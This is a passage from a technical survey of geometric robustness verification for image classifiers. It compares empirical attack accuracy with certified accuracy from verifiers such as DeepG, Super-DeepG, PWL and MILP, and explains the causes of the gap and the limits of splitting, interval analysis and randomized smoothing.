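A grid is also practical for two parameters. Testing shifts of up to 2 pixels either way along each axis, at intervals of 0.1 pixels, takes 41 × 41 = 1,681 images. With three parameters, the spacing usually has to be coarser. Engstrom and colleagues' grid tests shifts every 1.5 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR10 but only every 12 pixels on ImageNet, so the ImageNet figures in the table may still be several points too high.

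Random sampling covers a range less evenly than an even grid. Among 100 random angles between −30 and 30 degrees, the widest untested stretch is typically about 3 degrees, five times the spacing of a grid of the same size. If the classifier gets an image wrong on 1% of the range, 100 random samples miss the failure 37% of the time, but if it does so on 5% of the range, they miss it less than 1% of the time. This matters for the paired figures below, which all come from an attack with 100 random samples.

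### Attacks with more parameters

The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 31 values per parameter, two parameters need 961 images, four need about 920,000 and six need nearly 900 million. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) therefore returns to gradient search for general affine transformations. It writes the transformation as "no change" plus six small numbers, limits their combined size, and follows the gradient in all six. This covers scaling and shearing as well as rotation and shifts, but Engstrom and colleagues' results for three parameters give reason to doubt that such a search finds the worst case.

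Attacks that use free-form warps must rely on gradients, because these warps have far too many parameters for a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Xiao and colleagues that moves individual pixels, keeping the displacements smooth across the image and adjusting them to make a misclassification more likely. ADef, by Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2019), builds a harmful deformation iteratively. *DeformRS* cites it as evidence that warps too small to notice can fool a network. Researchers cannot use exhaustive search to check how close these attacks come to the worst warp, so empirical accuracy is less reliable for warps than for rotations.

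Cohen and colleagues mention a newer search-based method (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) that uses Hölder optimisation to assess geometric robustness. They set it aside as unsound. Such a method could lower empirical accuracy by finding more failures, but the images it classed as robust would not count towards certified accuracy.

### Paired figures from DeepG, converted to counts

Balunović and colleagues attacked and certified the same networks on the same images, which makes their 2019 results the most useful for measuring the gap. They calculated their percentages from only the correctly classified images among the 100 drawn.

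The table converts the percentages for all ten tests into counts out of 100 images. For CIFAR10 rotations, the network classified 74 images correctly. The attack succeeded on 10.8% of those (8 images), so the network withstood it on 66. DeepG certified 87.8% of the 74 (65 images).

| Dataset and range | Clean | Survive attack | Certified by DeepG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 98 | 86 | 12 |
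| MNIST, translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 100 | 99 | 77 | 22 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 66 |
| MNIST, shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 89 | 79 | 63 | 16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 84 | 81 | 60 | 21 |
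| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 85 | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 66 | 65 | 1 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 72 | 68 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 79 | 76 | 43 | 33 |

The counts in two rows are less certain than the rest. For Fashion-MNIST with scaling, rotation and shearing, the counts are approximate because the percentages don't match any whole number of images. For MNIST with scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness, 100 correct images is the most likely count given the network's accuracy of 99.3%, but a slightly smaller number would also fit.

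The gap is 1 to 16 images when θ is a single angle or scaling factor, and 21 to 66 images when θ has two or more parameters. Certified and empirical accuracy can be compared fairly within a row, but each row has its own network, so the rows don't show how the gap on any one network changes with the transformation.

The attack is also weaker in the rows with more parameters. One hundred samples cover a single angle densely, but for four parameters they are equivalent to a grid with only about three values of each. Some of the 66 undecided MNIST images may therefore be vulnerable to a better attack, but the table can't show how many.

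On the six MNIST networks that differ only in their training, again with shifts of up to 2 pixels, the gap ranges from 22 to 49 images:

| Training | Clean | Survive attack | Certified by DeepG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Augmentation | 99 | 95 | 46 | 49 |
| PGD | 99 | 54 | 20 | 34 |
| DiffAI | 100 | 49 | 17 | 32 |
| PGD and augmentation | 100 | 99 | 77 | 22 |
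| DiffAI and augmentation | 100 | 94 | 66 | 28 |

The network trained with augmentation alone has the widest gap, yet its certified and empirical accuracy are both far higher than those of the standard network, whose gap is 36. The gap is the share of images for which robustness is neither proved nor disproved. Attacks succeed on most images when a network is fragile, which limits the size of the gap, and a network that fails on every image has a gap of zero.

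### How much of the gap could be chance?

A different set of 100 images would give a different gap. If a share g of the images is undecided, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{100}}.$$

This is about 3 points for a gap of 12 and about 5 points for a gap of 33 or 66, so the large gaps in the table are far too wide to be due to sampling error.

The formula works because both figures come from the same images, so the gap is the share of images that withstand the attack but are not proved robust. If one team had measured 66% on 100 images and another had measured 65% on a different 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the 1-point difference would be almost uninformative.

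The formula is unsuitable for gaps close to zero. If one image in a sample of 100 is undecided, the 95% confidence interval for the gap on the full test set runs from almost 0 to 5.4 points, and if none is undecided, it runs from 0 to 3.6 points.

### Two rotation gaps that are closed or nearly closed

The 12 undecided MNIST images in the first row were robust, but DeepG had failed to prove it. Cohen and colleagues tested the same published network on the first 100 test images and got the same counts, 98 correct and 86 certified with cells of 6 degrees, so they almost certainly used the same images. With cells of 1 degree, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified all 98, so true robust accuracy on these images is exactly 98% and no gap remains.

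For CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees, Cohen and colleagues again found 74 correctly classified images and certified 65 of them. The attack by Balunović and colleagues had already broken 8 of the other 9, so true robust accuracy is either 65% or 66%. A finer search of the angles for the one remaining image might show which.

These two results show that a large difference between clean and certified accuracy can come from the network. On CIFAR10, the classifier misclassifies 8 of the 74 images at some rotation of up to 10 degrees, so no verifier could have certified them.

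### Combinations remain far apart

Most of the combinations in the table have no newer paired figures of this kind. Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG only on single transformations. The CIFAR10 network they used for shearing classifies 72 images correctly, the same number as the network Balunović and colleagues tested on rotation and shearing together. These are probably the same network. If so, verifiers can certify 69 images for shearing within ±2% alone but only 39 when rotation within ±2 degrees is added, although 68 withstood the attack on the combination.

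The gap is also small for scaling alone and much larger when scaling is combined with other changes. For the CIFAR10 network that classifies 79 images correctly, 75 are certified for scaling within ±1%. When rotation, contrast and brightness changes are added, 76 survive the attack and DeepG certified 43. Overall, the gap is at most 3 or 4 points for each single change and about 30 for the combinations.

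Batten and colleagues improved the figure for rotation and shearing on CIFAR10 from DeepG's 54.2% to 66.0%, but the remaining gap is unclear. No whole number of images out of 72 gives 66.0%. If the figure is a share of the correctly classified images in another sample, certified accuracy is about 45% and the gap is about 20 points. If it is a share of all 100 images, 66 are certified and 68 survive the attack, which leaves a gap of 2 points. They report no count that would show which reading is correct.

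The MILP verifier's counterexamples cannot replace an attack, because some may be images that no transformation produces. On the two-layer convolutional MNIST network, with rotations within 10 degrees, the verifier reported a counterexample for one of 50 images using single lines and for none using PWL's tighter enclosure. With PWL, it certified 48% of the images and left 52% undecided at the 30-minute limit. Testing the undecided images on a grid of a few hundred angles would show within seconds how many of them the network misclassifies.

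### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

If a paper reports no attack, the gap is at most clean accuracy minus certified accuracy, because empirical accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. The next table applies this bound to deterministic certificates for single transformations. It uses the higher of the certified rates that Cohen and colleagues obtained with two verifiers, Super-DeepG and Yang and colleagues' interval verifier, FGV. All figures are shares of the whole test sample.

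| Dataset and range | Images | Clean | Certified | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepG's networks* | | | | |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | 100 | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| MNIST, shearing ±2% | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel in both directions | 100 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±1% | 100 | 79% | 75% | 4 |
| CIFAR10, shearing ±2% | 100 | 72% | 69% | 3 |
| *Network from a verification competition* | | | | |
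| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 100 | 59% | 48% | 11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 100 | 59% | 36% | 23 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 100 | 59% | 18% | 41 |
| *Networks with certified geometric training* | | | | |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 10,000 | 99.2% | 94.3% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 17.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 10,000 | 27.3% | 19.4% | 7.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 10,000 | 26.1% | 15.9% | 10.2 |
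| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.1% | 12.9 |

The ceiling is low in the first five rows, where at most 4 of 100 images are undecided, so the gap on these samples is zero or small regardless of what an attack might find. With 10,000 images, sampling error adds less than half a point.

We can infer much less about the gap from a high ceiling. On DeepG's network, the ceiling for CIFAR10 rotations was 9 points, but the gap was 1. The Tiny ImageNet competition network had no geometric training, and such networks can lose much of their accuracy under rotation. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.0% to 45.0% by testing a grid of rotations alone, though they used angles of up to 30 degrees instead of 5. The 41 undecided images on Tiny ImageNet could therefore be mostly fragile, mostly robust or anything in between.

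The ceilings for the networks with certified training may also fall without any attack, because Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's cells for those networks only to match FGV's rate.

An attack would take little compute for any of these tests, since each has only one or two parameters. Testing every tenth of a degree from −5 to 5 takes 101 runs per image, or about 10,000 for the competition network's 100 images. For the Tiny ImageNet rotation result, an attack would add little to the compute needed for certification, and it would replace the 41-point upper bound on the gap with a measured value.

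### Warps

In one special case of free-form warps, grey images without a flow limit, the pixel ranges are exact, so a complete verifier can show which images are fragile as well as which are robust. On the small DiffAI network that Ruoss and colleagues tested on MNIST at δ = 0.4, the MILP solver certified 76% of the correctly classified images. The other 24% are fragile, so the gap between certified and true robust accuracy is zero, apart from possible rounding errors in the solver. The network's clean accuracy is 94.5%, so both certified and true robust accuracy are about 72% of all images.

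For smooth warps and colour images, the solver's counterexamples may be spurious. With a flow limit of 0.1 on the same network, the solver certified 84% of the correctly classified images. The other 16% could be vulnerable, or robust but unproved. Only a warping attack within the same flow limit could show that some of them fail.

### Smoothed classifiers

Probabilistic certificates apply to the smoothed classifier's vote, so the upper figure must be the accuracy of that vote, not of the underlying network. *DeformRS* and *TSS* (Li and colleagues) both report the vote's accuracy on untransformed images, which again gives a ceiling. All the certificates in the table have a failure probability of 0.1% per image.

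| Dataset and range | Method | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | *DeformRS* | 98.3% | 96.9% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | *DeformRS* | 93.1% | 91.8% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±30° | *DeformRS* | 93.1% | 87.8% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±10° | *DeformRS* | 40.0% | 39.0% | 1.0 |
| MNIST, scaling ±20% | *DeformRS* | 99.0% | 98.7% | 0.3 |
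| CIFAR10, scaling ±20% | *DeformRS* | 93.5% | 90.5% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, scaling ±20% | *DeformRS* | 48.2% | 40.8% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | TSS | 46.2% | 30.4% | 15.8 |

For *DeformRS*, the clean figure is the certified accuracy at a radius of zero. It leaves out images on which the vote was too close to certify anything, so the true clean accuracy and the ceiling it sets may be slightly higher.

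For transformations with one parameter, *DeformRS* has a small gap even on ImageNet, but its guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover images that arrive already rotated. TSS does cover images that the attacker has already transformed, and the upper limit on its gap is larger, at 15.8 points. Li and colleagues also tested TSS with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Each image that such an attack breaks lowers empirical accuracy and so reduces the gap below that limit.

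The ceiling also depends on the strength of the smoothing noise. For TSS on ImageNet, it is 46 points with weak noise (σ = 0.25), 16 with σ = 0.5 and 12 with σ = 1. Although σ = 1 gives the lowest ceiling, it certifies fewer images than σ = 0.5.

Combining transformations widens the range of possible gaps here as well. *DeformRS* certified 50.4% of CIFAR10 images against rotation, scaling and shifts together. Judging by the certified rates at nearby radii, this network appears to have used σ = 0.3, a setting at which the vote was correct on at least 88% of untransformed images. The ceiling on the gap is therefore at least 38 points. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of at least 19 points on MNIST.

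A grid attack could also test these classifiers, but it would need a new vote at every grid point. With 201 angles and 1,000 random copies per vote, a single image takes 201,000 network runs. Using fewer copies would require less computation, but some of the failures found would then come from sampling error in close votes, at angles where the smoothed classifier is correct.

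## What causes the gap?

An image falls into the gap between empirical and certified accuracy when the attack doesn't break it and the verifier doesn't prove it robust. There are four possible causes:

- Loose enclosure: the set passed to the network contains images that no transformation can produce, and the network misclassifies one of them.
- Loose propagation: the network classifies everything in the enclosure correctly, but the verifier's bounds on the class scores are too wide to prove it.
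- Exhausted time or memory: the verifier stops before it has settled the image.
- A missed failure: some transformation does change the prediction, but the attack never tried it.

If the empirical attack missed a failure, the image is fragile and no verifier could certify it. In the other cases, better verification might still prove the image robust. Most published rates reflect several causes at once, but a few experiments nearly isolate one.

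### One exact box and several verifiers

For grey images warped without a flow limit, Ruoss and colleagues compute the exact range of each pixel, so the resulting box does not contribute to the gap. Starting from the same box on their PGD-trained MNIST network at δ = 0.4, DeepPoly certified 6% of the images and MILP certified 89%. DeepPoly therefore lost at least 83 percentage points in propagation, where it bounds every unstable ReLU with straight lines. The k-ReLU verifier recovered some of this loss and certified 24%.

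The remaining 11% could be fragile images or ones on which the solver ran out of time. MILP averaged 48.6 seconds per image, and each solver run had a 5-minute limit, so up to 16 of the 100 images may have reached the limit.

The loss in propagation depends strongly on training. When the same architecture was trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly certified 74% of images and MILP certified 76%. The other 24% are fragile, so DeepPoly lost only 2 points in propagation. On ConvBig, a larger network trained with DiffAI, MILP certified 84% but took 275.5 seconds on average. As many as nine in ten images may have reached the time limit, so the uncertified 16% could be fragile images, timeouts or a mixture.

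### A breakdown for pixel noise

Pixel noise also gives the verifier an exact input set, since the allowed images fill a box. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used pixel noise to measure how much accuracy even the best relaxation of a certain kind must lose.

For an unstable ReLU with input z, the tightest convex enclosure of the output is a triangle, bounded above by the usual straight line and below by both 0 and z. DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one of the two lower lines, but a linear program can use all three lines for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues prove that no verifier that gives each ReLU its own convex relaxation can beat this linear program, provided that linear programs also compute every neuron's input range. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Several verifiers solve the dual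 problem instead, but they face the same limit.

Solving one or more linear programs per neuron is far too slow for routine use. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with the published error rates converted to accuracies. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss. The fast relaxation is a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter, which was also used for the certified training. The exact solver uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) with a one-hour limit.

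| Training and noise ε | Survive attack | Exact solver | Best single-ReLU relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 33.15% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Standard, 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52% to 89.84% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| Standard, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 34.30% | 24.15% |

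A single number in the third column means the solver settled every image. In the first row, the gap between the attack and the fast relaxation is 4.93 points. Failures that the attack missed account for 1.06 points, and shortcuts in the fast relaxation account for 1.08. The other 2.79 points come from relaxing one ReLU at a time and are unavoidable with that approach.

The gap on the adversarially trained network is 55.48 points. The two relaxations lose at least 37 of these, another 18 come from images the solver had not settled after an hour, and the attack missed at least 0.4. Better linear programming recovers only about 10 points, so Salman and colleagues concluded that faster and tighter relaxations of the same kind would not close the gap.

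These networks are tiny and the perturbation is noise, so the percentages don't apply to rotations. But as in the results for warps, propagation causes most of the loss on networks without certified training and much less of it on networks trained for certification.

The barrier applies only to verifiers that use the triangle relaxation or a looser one. Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness that a better method could reduce: bounding each neuron in a layer separately, letting loose bounds in early layers widen later ones, and losing precision at each unstable ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation for single neurons. On a set of benchmark networks, its fast verifier outperformed the best possible verifier subject to the original barrier. MILP avoids the barrier by splitting each unstable ReLU into its two cases.

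### What smaller cells recovered

For rotations, the enclosure is never exact, and parameter splitting tightens both the enclosure and the propagation. Tests by Cohen and colleagues on DeepG's MNIST network show the combined effect for rotations within ±30 degrees. Shrinking the cells from 6 degrees to 1 raised the number of images Super-DeepG certified from 86 of 100 to 98, which is every image the network classified correctly. Both runs used the same number of samples and the same number of pieces for the correction.

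The 12 additional images must have failed because of both the loose enclosure and the loose propagation. Lack of time was not the cause, since the run with large cells took only 1.14 seconds per image.

Fitting the lines more carefully within the same cells hardly helps. Extra samples make little difference, and Cohen and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they raised the number of correction pieces from 250 to 25,000. The limitation is that a straight line can't closely follow a pixel value that rises and falls. A 6-degree rotation moves the corners of an MNIST image by two pixels, so a pixel there can go from black to white and back within one cell.

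Batten and colleagues' results on the same network suggest how much each cause contributes to the gap. If they also used 6-degree cells, which is unclear, replacing DeepPoly with a MILP verifier recovered 3 of the 12 images, and adding a second line on each side recovered 2 more. The other 7 needed smaller cells or more solver time.

The causes also interact. When Batten and colleagues used a single cell for rotations within 10 degrees, the solver had timed out on nearly all the uncertified images, so the second line helped mainly by letting it finish sooner. Their shearing test on a fully connected network shows the enclosure's effect more clearly, because the solver reached an answer for every image. In that test, three of the 50 images had failed only because the enclosure was loose.

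### Why enough splitting settles almost every image

Suppose that the network classifies an image correctly over the whole range of θ, with a margin of at least m over every rival class. For a cell of width w, the verifier computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the margin. Suppose also that these bounds are never more than Cw apart, for some constant C. Since the true margin is at least m, U is at least m too, and therefore

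$$L\ge U-Cw\ge m-Cw.$$

This is positive whenever w is smaller than m/C, so cells narrower than m/C are enough to certify the image.

Interval propagation has such a constant for every ReLU network. A ReLU never widens an interval, and a weighted sum multiplies its width by at most the sum of the absolute weights. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by at most the largest such sum. If the largest sum is 10 in each of four layers, the network can widen an interval by a factor of up to 10,000. If the pixel intervals widen by at most 1 per degree, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then C is 10,000 per degree.

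With m = 1, the cells must be narrower than 0.0001 degrees, so a range of 20 degrees needs about 200,000. This is realistic, since FGV, the fast interval verifier, used 100,000 cells for CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees on a network trained for it.

Splitting also makes attacks reliable. Suppose the margin falls to −m or lower at some θ. The true margins within a cell differ by at most Cw, so if the cells are narrower than m/C, the network also misclassifies the image at the midpoint of the cell containing θ, and testing every midpoint finds the failure. A program that bounds every cell, tests its midpoint and keeps halving the undecided cells will eventually settle every image, except in the unlikely case that the smallest margin is exactly zero.

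The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding widens the bounds by an amount that doesn't shrink with the cell, so an image whose margin is smaller than that amount remains undecided. Rounding may be why FGV stalled at 23%.

Linear bounds need far fewer cells than intervals because they can follow the change in a pixel or score within each cell. For a hypothetical pixel value of θ − θ²/2 on a cell from 0 to 0.1, the constant minimum and maximum are 0.095 apart, while the best pair of lines is never more than 0.00125 apart. Halving the cell roughly halves the width of the interval but quarters the distance between the lines. At kinks in the pixel curve and at unstable ReLUs, that distance shrinks only in proportion to the cell's width, so the advantage for a whole network is smaller, though still about 60-fold on the CIFAR10 network trained for FGV.

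### Why splitting fails with many parameters

The same argument holds for several parameters if w is the longest side of a cell, but the cells multiply. If a second parameter also needs 200,000 cells, the two together need

$$200{,}000^2 = 4\times10^{10}.$$

FGV processed about 22,500 cells per second for CIFAR10 rotations in Cohen and colleagues' tests. At that speed, 200,000 cells take 9 seconds, while 4 × 10¹⁰ take about 20 days for a single image.

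Tighter bounds therefore matter more as the number of parameters grows. Reducing C by a factor of 10 cuts the number of cells by a factor of 10 for one parameter and 10,000 for four. This helps explain why DeepG's linear bounds certified many images under combined transformations, while interval bounds requiring similar computation certified almost none.

Computing the lines also becomes slower as the number of parameters grows. To correct the lines, Super-DeepG divides each side of the cell into N pieces, which gives N^d pieces for d parameters. With N = 250, that means 250 pieces for one parameter, 62,500 for two and about 3.9 billion for four, for every pixel in every cell. A coarser grid would require less computation but loosen the enclosure. Cohen and colleagues' published tests cover at most the two parameters of a translation.

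Splitting the parameters is infeasible for a free-form warp of a 28×28 image, which has 1,568 displacement components. Halving the range of every component once would produce about 10⁴⁷² cells, each still half as wide as the original range. The convergence argument remains valid, but no computer could process that many cells.

MILP and other branch-and-bound verifiers can split ReLUs instead of displacements, so the number of cases depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, not on how many pixels can move. This is why MILP could determine in seconds whether a small network's classifications of images were robust to warps with 1,568 parameters. But larger networks have so many unstable ReLUs that complete verification becomes infeasible, as Han and Kim note.

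Another option for smooth warps, which Ruoss and colleagues did not test, is to split only the range of displacements of one pixel near the centre. With a flow limit of γ = 0.001, no other pixel's displacement in an MNIST image can differ from that pixel's by more than 0.028 pixels in either direction. At δ = 0.4, a grid of 16 × 16 cells would therefore confine every pixel to within about 0.053 pixels of a known shift, instead of 0.4. This advantage disappears as γ grows, because the other pixels can then move more independently.

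### Do the theoretical limits survive splitting?

The convex relaxation barrier applies to one input set at a time. If an unstable ReLU's input ranges from l to u, the triangle is loosest at z = 0, where it allows an output as high as

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}\le\frac{u-l}{4}.$$

The error is at most a quarter of the input's width. Smaller cells reduce that width, and a ReLU whose input doesn't change sign within a cell needs no relaxation. For rotation, the barrier increases the number of cells required but doesn't limit certified accuracy. For free-form warps, where a verifier has to handle the whole range at once, it can still limit the accuracy that methods such as DeepPoly certify. Ruoss and colleagues did not run the best single-ReLU relaxation, so it is unknown how much of DeepPoly's 83-point loss is due to the barrier.

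Interval analysis has stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. A classifier can be robust at every distance below 1 from each point, but the paper proves that interval analysis cannot verify this for all three points and all those distances on any ReLU network, whatever its size or design.

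The proof uses the fact that such a network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. If a network gives the same output at two different points, then for some range strictly between them, interval analysis computes an interval that contains that output. So there is a range inside (−1, 1) on which the network's output is always positive but the computed interval contains 0.

A simple network for these points shows what splitting changes:

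$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For x between −0.8 and 0.8, the true output is at least 0.2. Interval analysis allows both ReLUs to reach 0.8 at once, so it returns a minimum of −0.6. Splitting the range at 0 leaves one ReLU at 0 throughout each half. Interval analysis then returns a minimum of exactly 0.2 on both halves, and the proof succeeds with two cells.

A second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. If the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each point, interval analysis cannot prove it robust within a distance α of every point once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. The proof becomes impossible at nine points for α = 0.5 and at 25 for α = 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust on such points do exist, but fitting the alternating labels requires neurons with steep, opposing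 slopes, and interval analysis adds up the sizes of these slopes instead of letting them cancel.

Both theorems require a proof over a single unsplit interval around each point. A given network has a finite C, so if its margin over the interval is positive, splitting the interval into finitely many cells is enough for a proof. The three-point theorem also requires proofs at distances arbitrarily close to 1, where the margin shrinks to zero. It does not rule out proofs at a fixed distance such as 0.99. An earlier result cited by Mirman and colleagues shows that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function, although training may not find them.

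Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap in certified training against pixel noise, where the best certified accuracy on CIFAR10 was about 60% and the best clean accuracy was above 95%. The explanation is plausible because a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the verifier cannot split them all, but it has not been established. Neither theorem rules out certifying a rotation with an interval verifier if the cells are small enough.

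### What remains for smoothed classifiers

A smoothing certificate doesn't propagate bounds, so unstable ReLUs don't affect it. If the random parameter adds to θ, as in *DeformRS*, the certificate doesn't use an enclosure either. But it uses only the vote probabilities, which don't identify the angles where the network errs.

In the earlier example with σ = 30 degrees, a network that is right exactly when the total angle is within 58.8 degrees of upright casts 95% of its votes for the correct class on an upright image. The smoothed classifier then stays correct for rotations of up to about 59 degrees. Even with p_A known to be 0.95, the formula certifies only 49 degrees, because it must allow for all the errors lying on one side. Another network with the same vote share could fail just beyond 49 degrees, so no formula based on this share alone could certify more. Estimating the share from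 1,000 votes lowers the certified radius to the 44 degrees calculated earlier.

More votes would recover the 5 degrees lost to sampling, but the other 10 degrees require votes at other angles. In this example, if the system rotates the original by 40 degrees plus the random angle, about 73% of the votes are correct. A thousand of these votes would certify rotations within about 16 degrees of 40, which raises the upper limit of the proven range from 44 to 56 degrees. This is another form of parameter splitting, and it requires just as much computation when there are many parameters. Each additional set of votes also adds a small chance of a false certificate.

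TSS reintroduces the loose enclosure, because no rotation or scaling can produce most of the images in each ball of pixel noise it certifies. A classifier can therefore be robust to every rotation in the range and still fail certification because it is too sensitive to noise. Sampling more angles shrinks the distance each ball has to cover, but each added angle requires thousands more runs of the network.

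## What do the certificates cover outside the benchmarks?

A certificate covers one image, one formula for the transformation, one range of the parameter θ and one rule for filling the parts of the frame that the transformation leaves empty. If any of these changes, the proof no longer applies. A classifier certified on one photograph of a stop sign for rotations within ±10 degrees may still fail at 11 degrees, or on another photograph of the same sign.

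Certified accuracy on a test set is only a statistical estimate for new images from the same source, and it gives no basis for predicting results on images from another source, such as a different camera. An operator could run the verifier on each incoming image, but a successful proof would show only that the prediction stays the same when that image is transformed within the verified range, and the prediction may still be wrong.

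### How camera motion becomes a pixel formula

On robots, cars and aircraft, images change mostly because the camera moves. Rotating or shearing a captured image imitates this only roughly, so Durand and colleagues verify classifiers against the camera motion itself. Their method is for mostly flat scenes, such as road markings, traffic signs and runways.

The homography between two pictures of a flat surface is a 3×3 matrix:

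$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{h}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

K⁻¹, applied first, turns a pixel into a ray leaving the first camera. The bracket accounts for the camera's rotation R and translation t, where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and h is the distance to that surface. K then turns the ray back into a pixel. To find the source of an output pixel (u, v), the verifier applies the inverse of the whole matrix to (u, v, 1), which gives (a, b, c). The source position is (a/c, b/c).

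The number c reflects the depth of the scene along the ray. For ordinary rotation, scaling and shearing it equals 1 everywhere, so there is nothing to divide by. When the camera turns sideways (yaw), c varies across the picture. With (u, v) measured from the image centre and a focal length of f pixels, the vertical coordinate of the source is

$$v_0=\frac{f\,v}{f\cos\theta-u\sin\theta}.$$

Take a picture 32 pixels wide, with f = 48 and θ = 5 degrees. At the left edge, v₀ is 0.975v, so the content there grows vertically by about 2.5%. At the right edge, v₀ is 1.034v and the content shrinks. Horizontal lines above and below the centre therefore converge to the right. The whole picture also moves sideways by more than 4 pixels, much farther than in most of the translation benchmarks. (The value of f is an inference. Durand and colleagues report that the denominator first reaches zero at about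 72 degrees, which puts f at roughly three times half the image width.)

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the term containing n and h disappears, so the formula holds for any scene, flat or not. If the camera changes position, the surface matters, and Durand and colleagues assume it is the ground below a level camera. Moving sideways then shears the picture, because nearer ground shifts more. Moving up or down stretches it vertically, and moving forward changes the perspective. Only the ratio of the movement to the camera's height enters these formulas, so the effect of a range of "0 to 1 metre" on the image depends on that height.

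The choice of surface also limits what the certificates cover. If a camera moves sideways in front of an upright sign that faces it, the sign's image shifts as a whole and does not shear. A certificate for sideways motion over flat ground doesn't cover that shift.

### Extending PWL to camera motion

PWL, the method by Batten and colleagues that encloses each pixel curve between pairs of lines, fits the lines to sampled pixel values. This step works for a homography without any change. The correction that follows needs a new Lipschitz constant L for the distance between line and curve. Durand and colleagues use

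$$L=|w|+\left|\tfrac{\partial I}{\partial u}\right|\max_\theta\left|\tfrac{du_0}{d\theta}\right|+\left|\tfrac{\partial I}{\partial v}\right|\max_\theta\left|\tfrac{dv_0}{d\theta}\right|,$$

where w is the steepest slope among the lines and I is the interpolated brightness. For yaw, the horizontal source position moves at the speed

$$\frac{du_0}{d\theta}=\frac{f\,(f^2+u^2)}{(f\cos\theta-u\sin\theta)^2}.$$

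Because the denominator is squared, this speed grows quickly as the denominator approaches zero. It hardly varies over small ranges. At the right edge of the example picture, for instance, it rises from 0.93 pixels per degree at θ = 0 to 1.0 at 5 degrees. Durand and colleagues derive a short list of angles at which the speed can peak, so the program evaluates only those.

Batten and colleagues reported in an April 2026 erratum that their PWL code had left out |w|, the absolute slope of the bounding line, when computing the Lipschitz constant. If the line and the curve slope in opposite directions, the gap between them changes at the sum of their absolute slopes, so without |w| the constant can be too small and the enclosure unsound. They didn't say whether any published certificate changed. Super-DeepG also takes its Lipschitz constants from this code, and it is unclear whether the omission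 affects it.

The new program's headline speed gain of 89% means it takes 89% less time, so it is about nine times as fast. Durand and colleagues measured this on plain rotations, which the original PWL can also handle. For a range of 5 degrees, the average time to bound one image on a laptop fell from 910 to 99 seconds for CIFAR10 and from 88 to 7 seconds for MNIST. For 20 degrees the gain was smaller, from 891 to 531 seconds on CIFAR10. Part of the gain comes from halving the range of θ at the start of the search, which cuts the number of steps, and part from processing pixels in parallel. With the same number of search steps, the new program still took 53% to 85% less time.

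Super-DeepG's formula for the lines uses only sampled pixel values and a Lipschitz constant, so it should also work for yaw, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it on camera motion.

### Why a low certified rate doesn't prove vulnerability

Durand and colleagues used VENUS, the MILP-based verifier, to test networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images per dataset. GTSRB is a benchmark of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of cases certified.

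| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (plain rotation), 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
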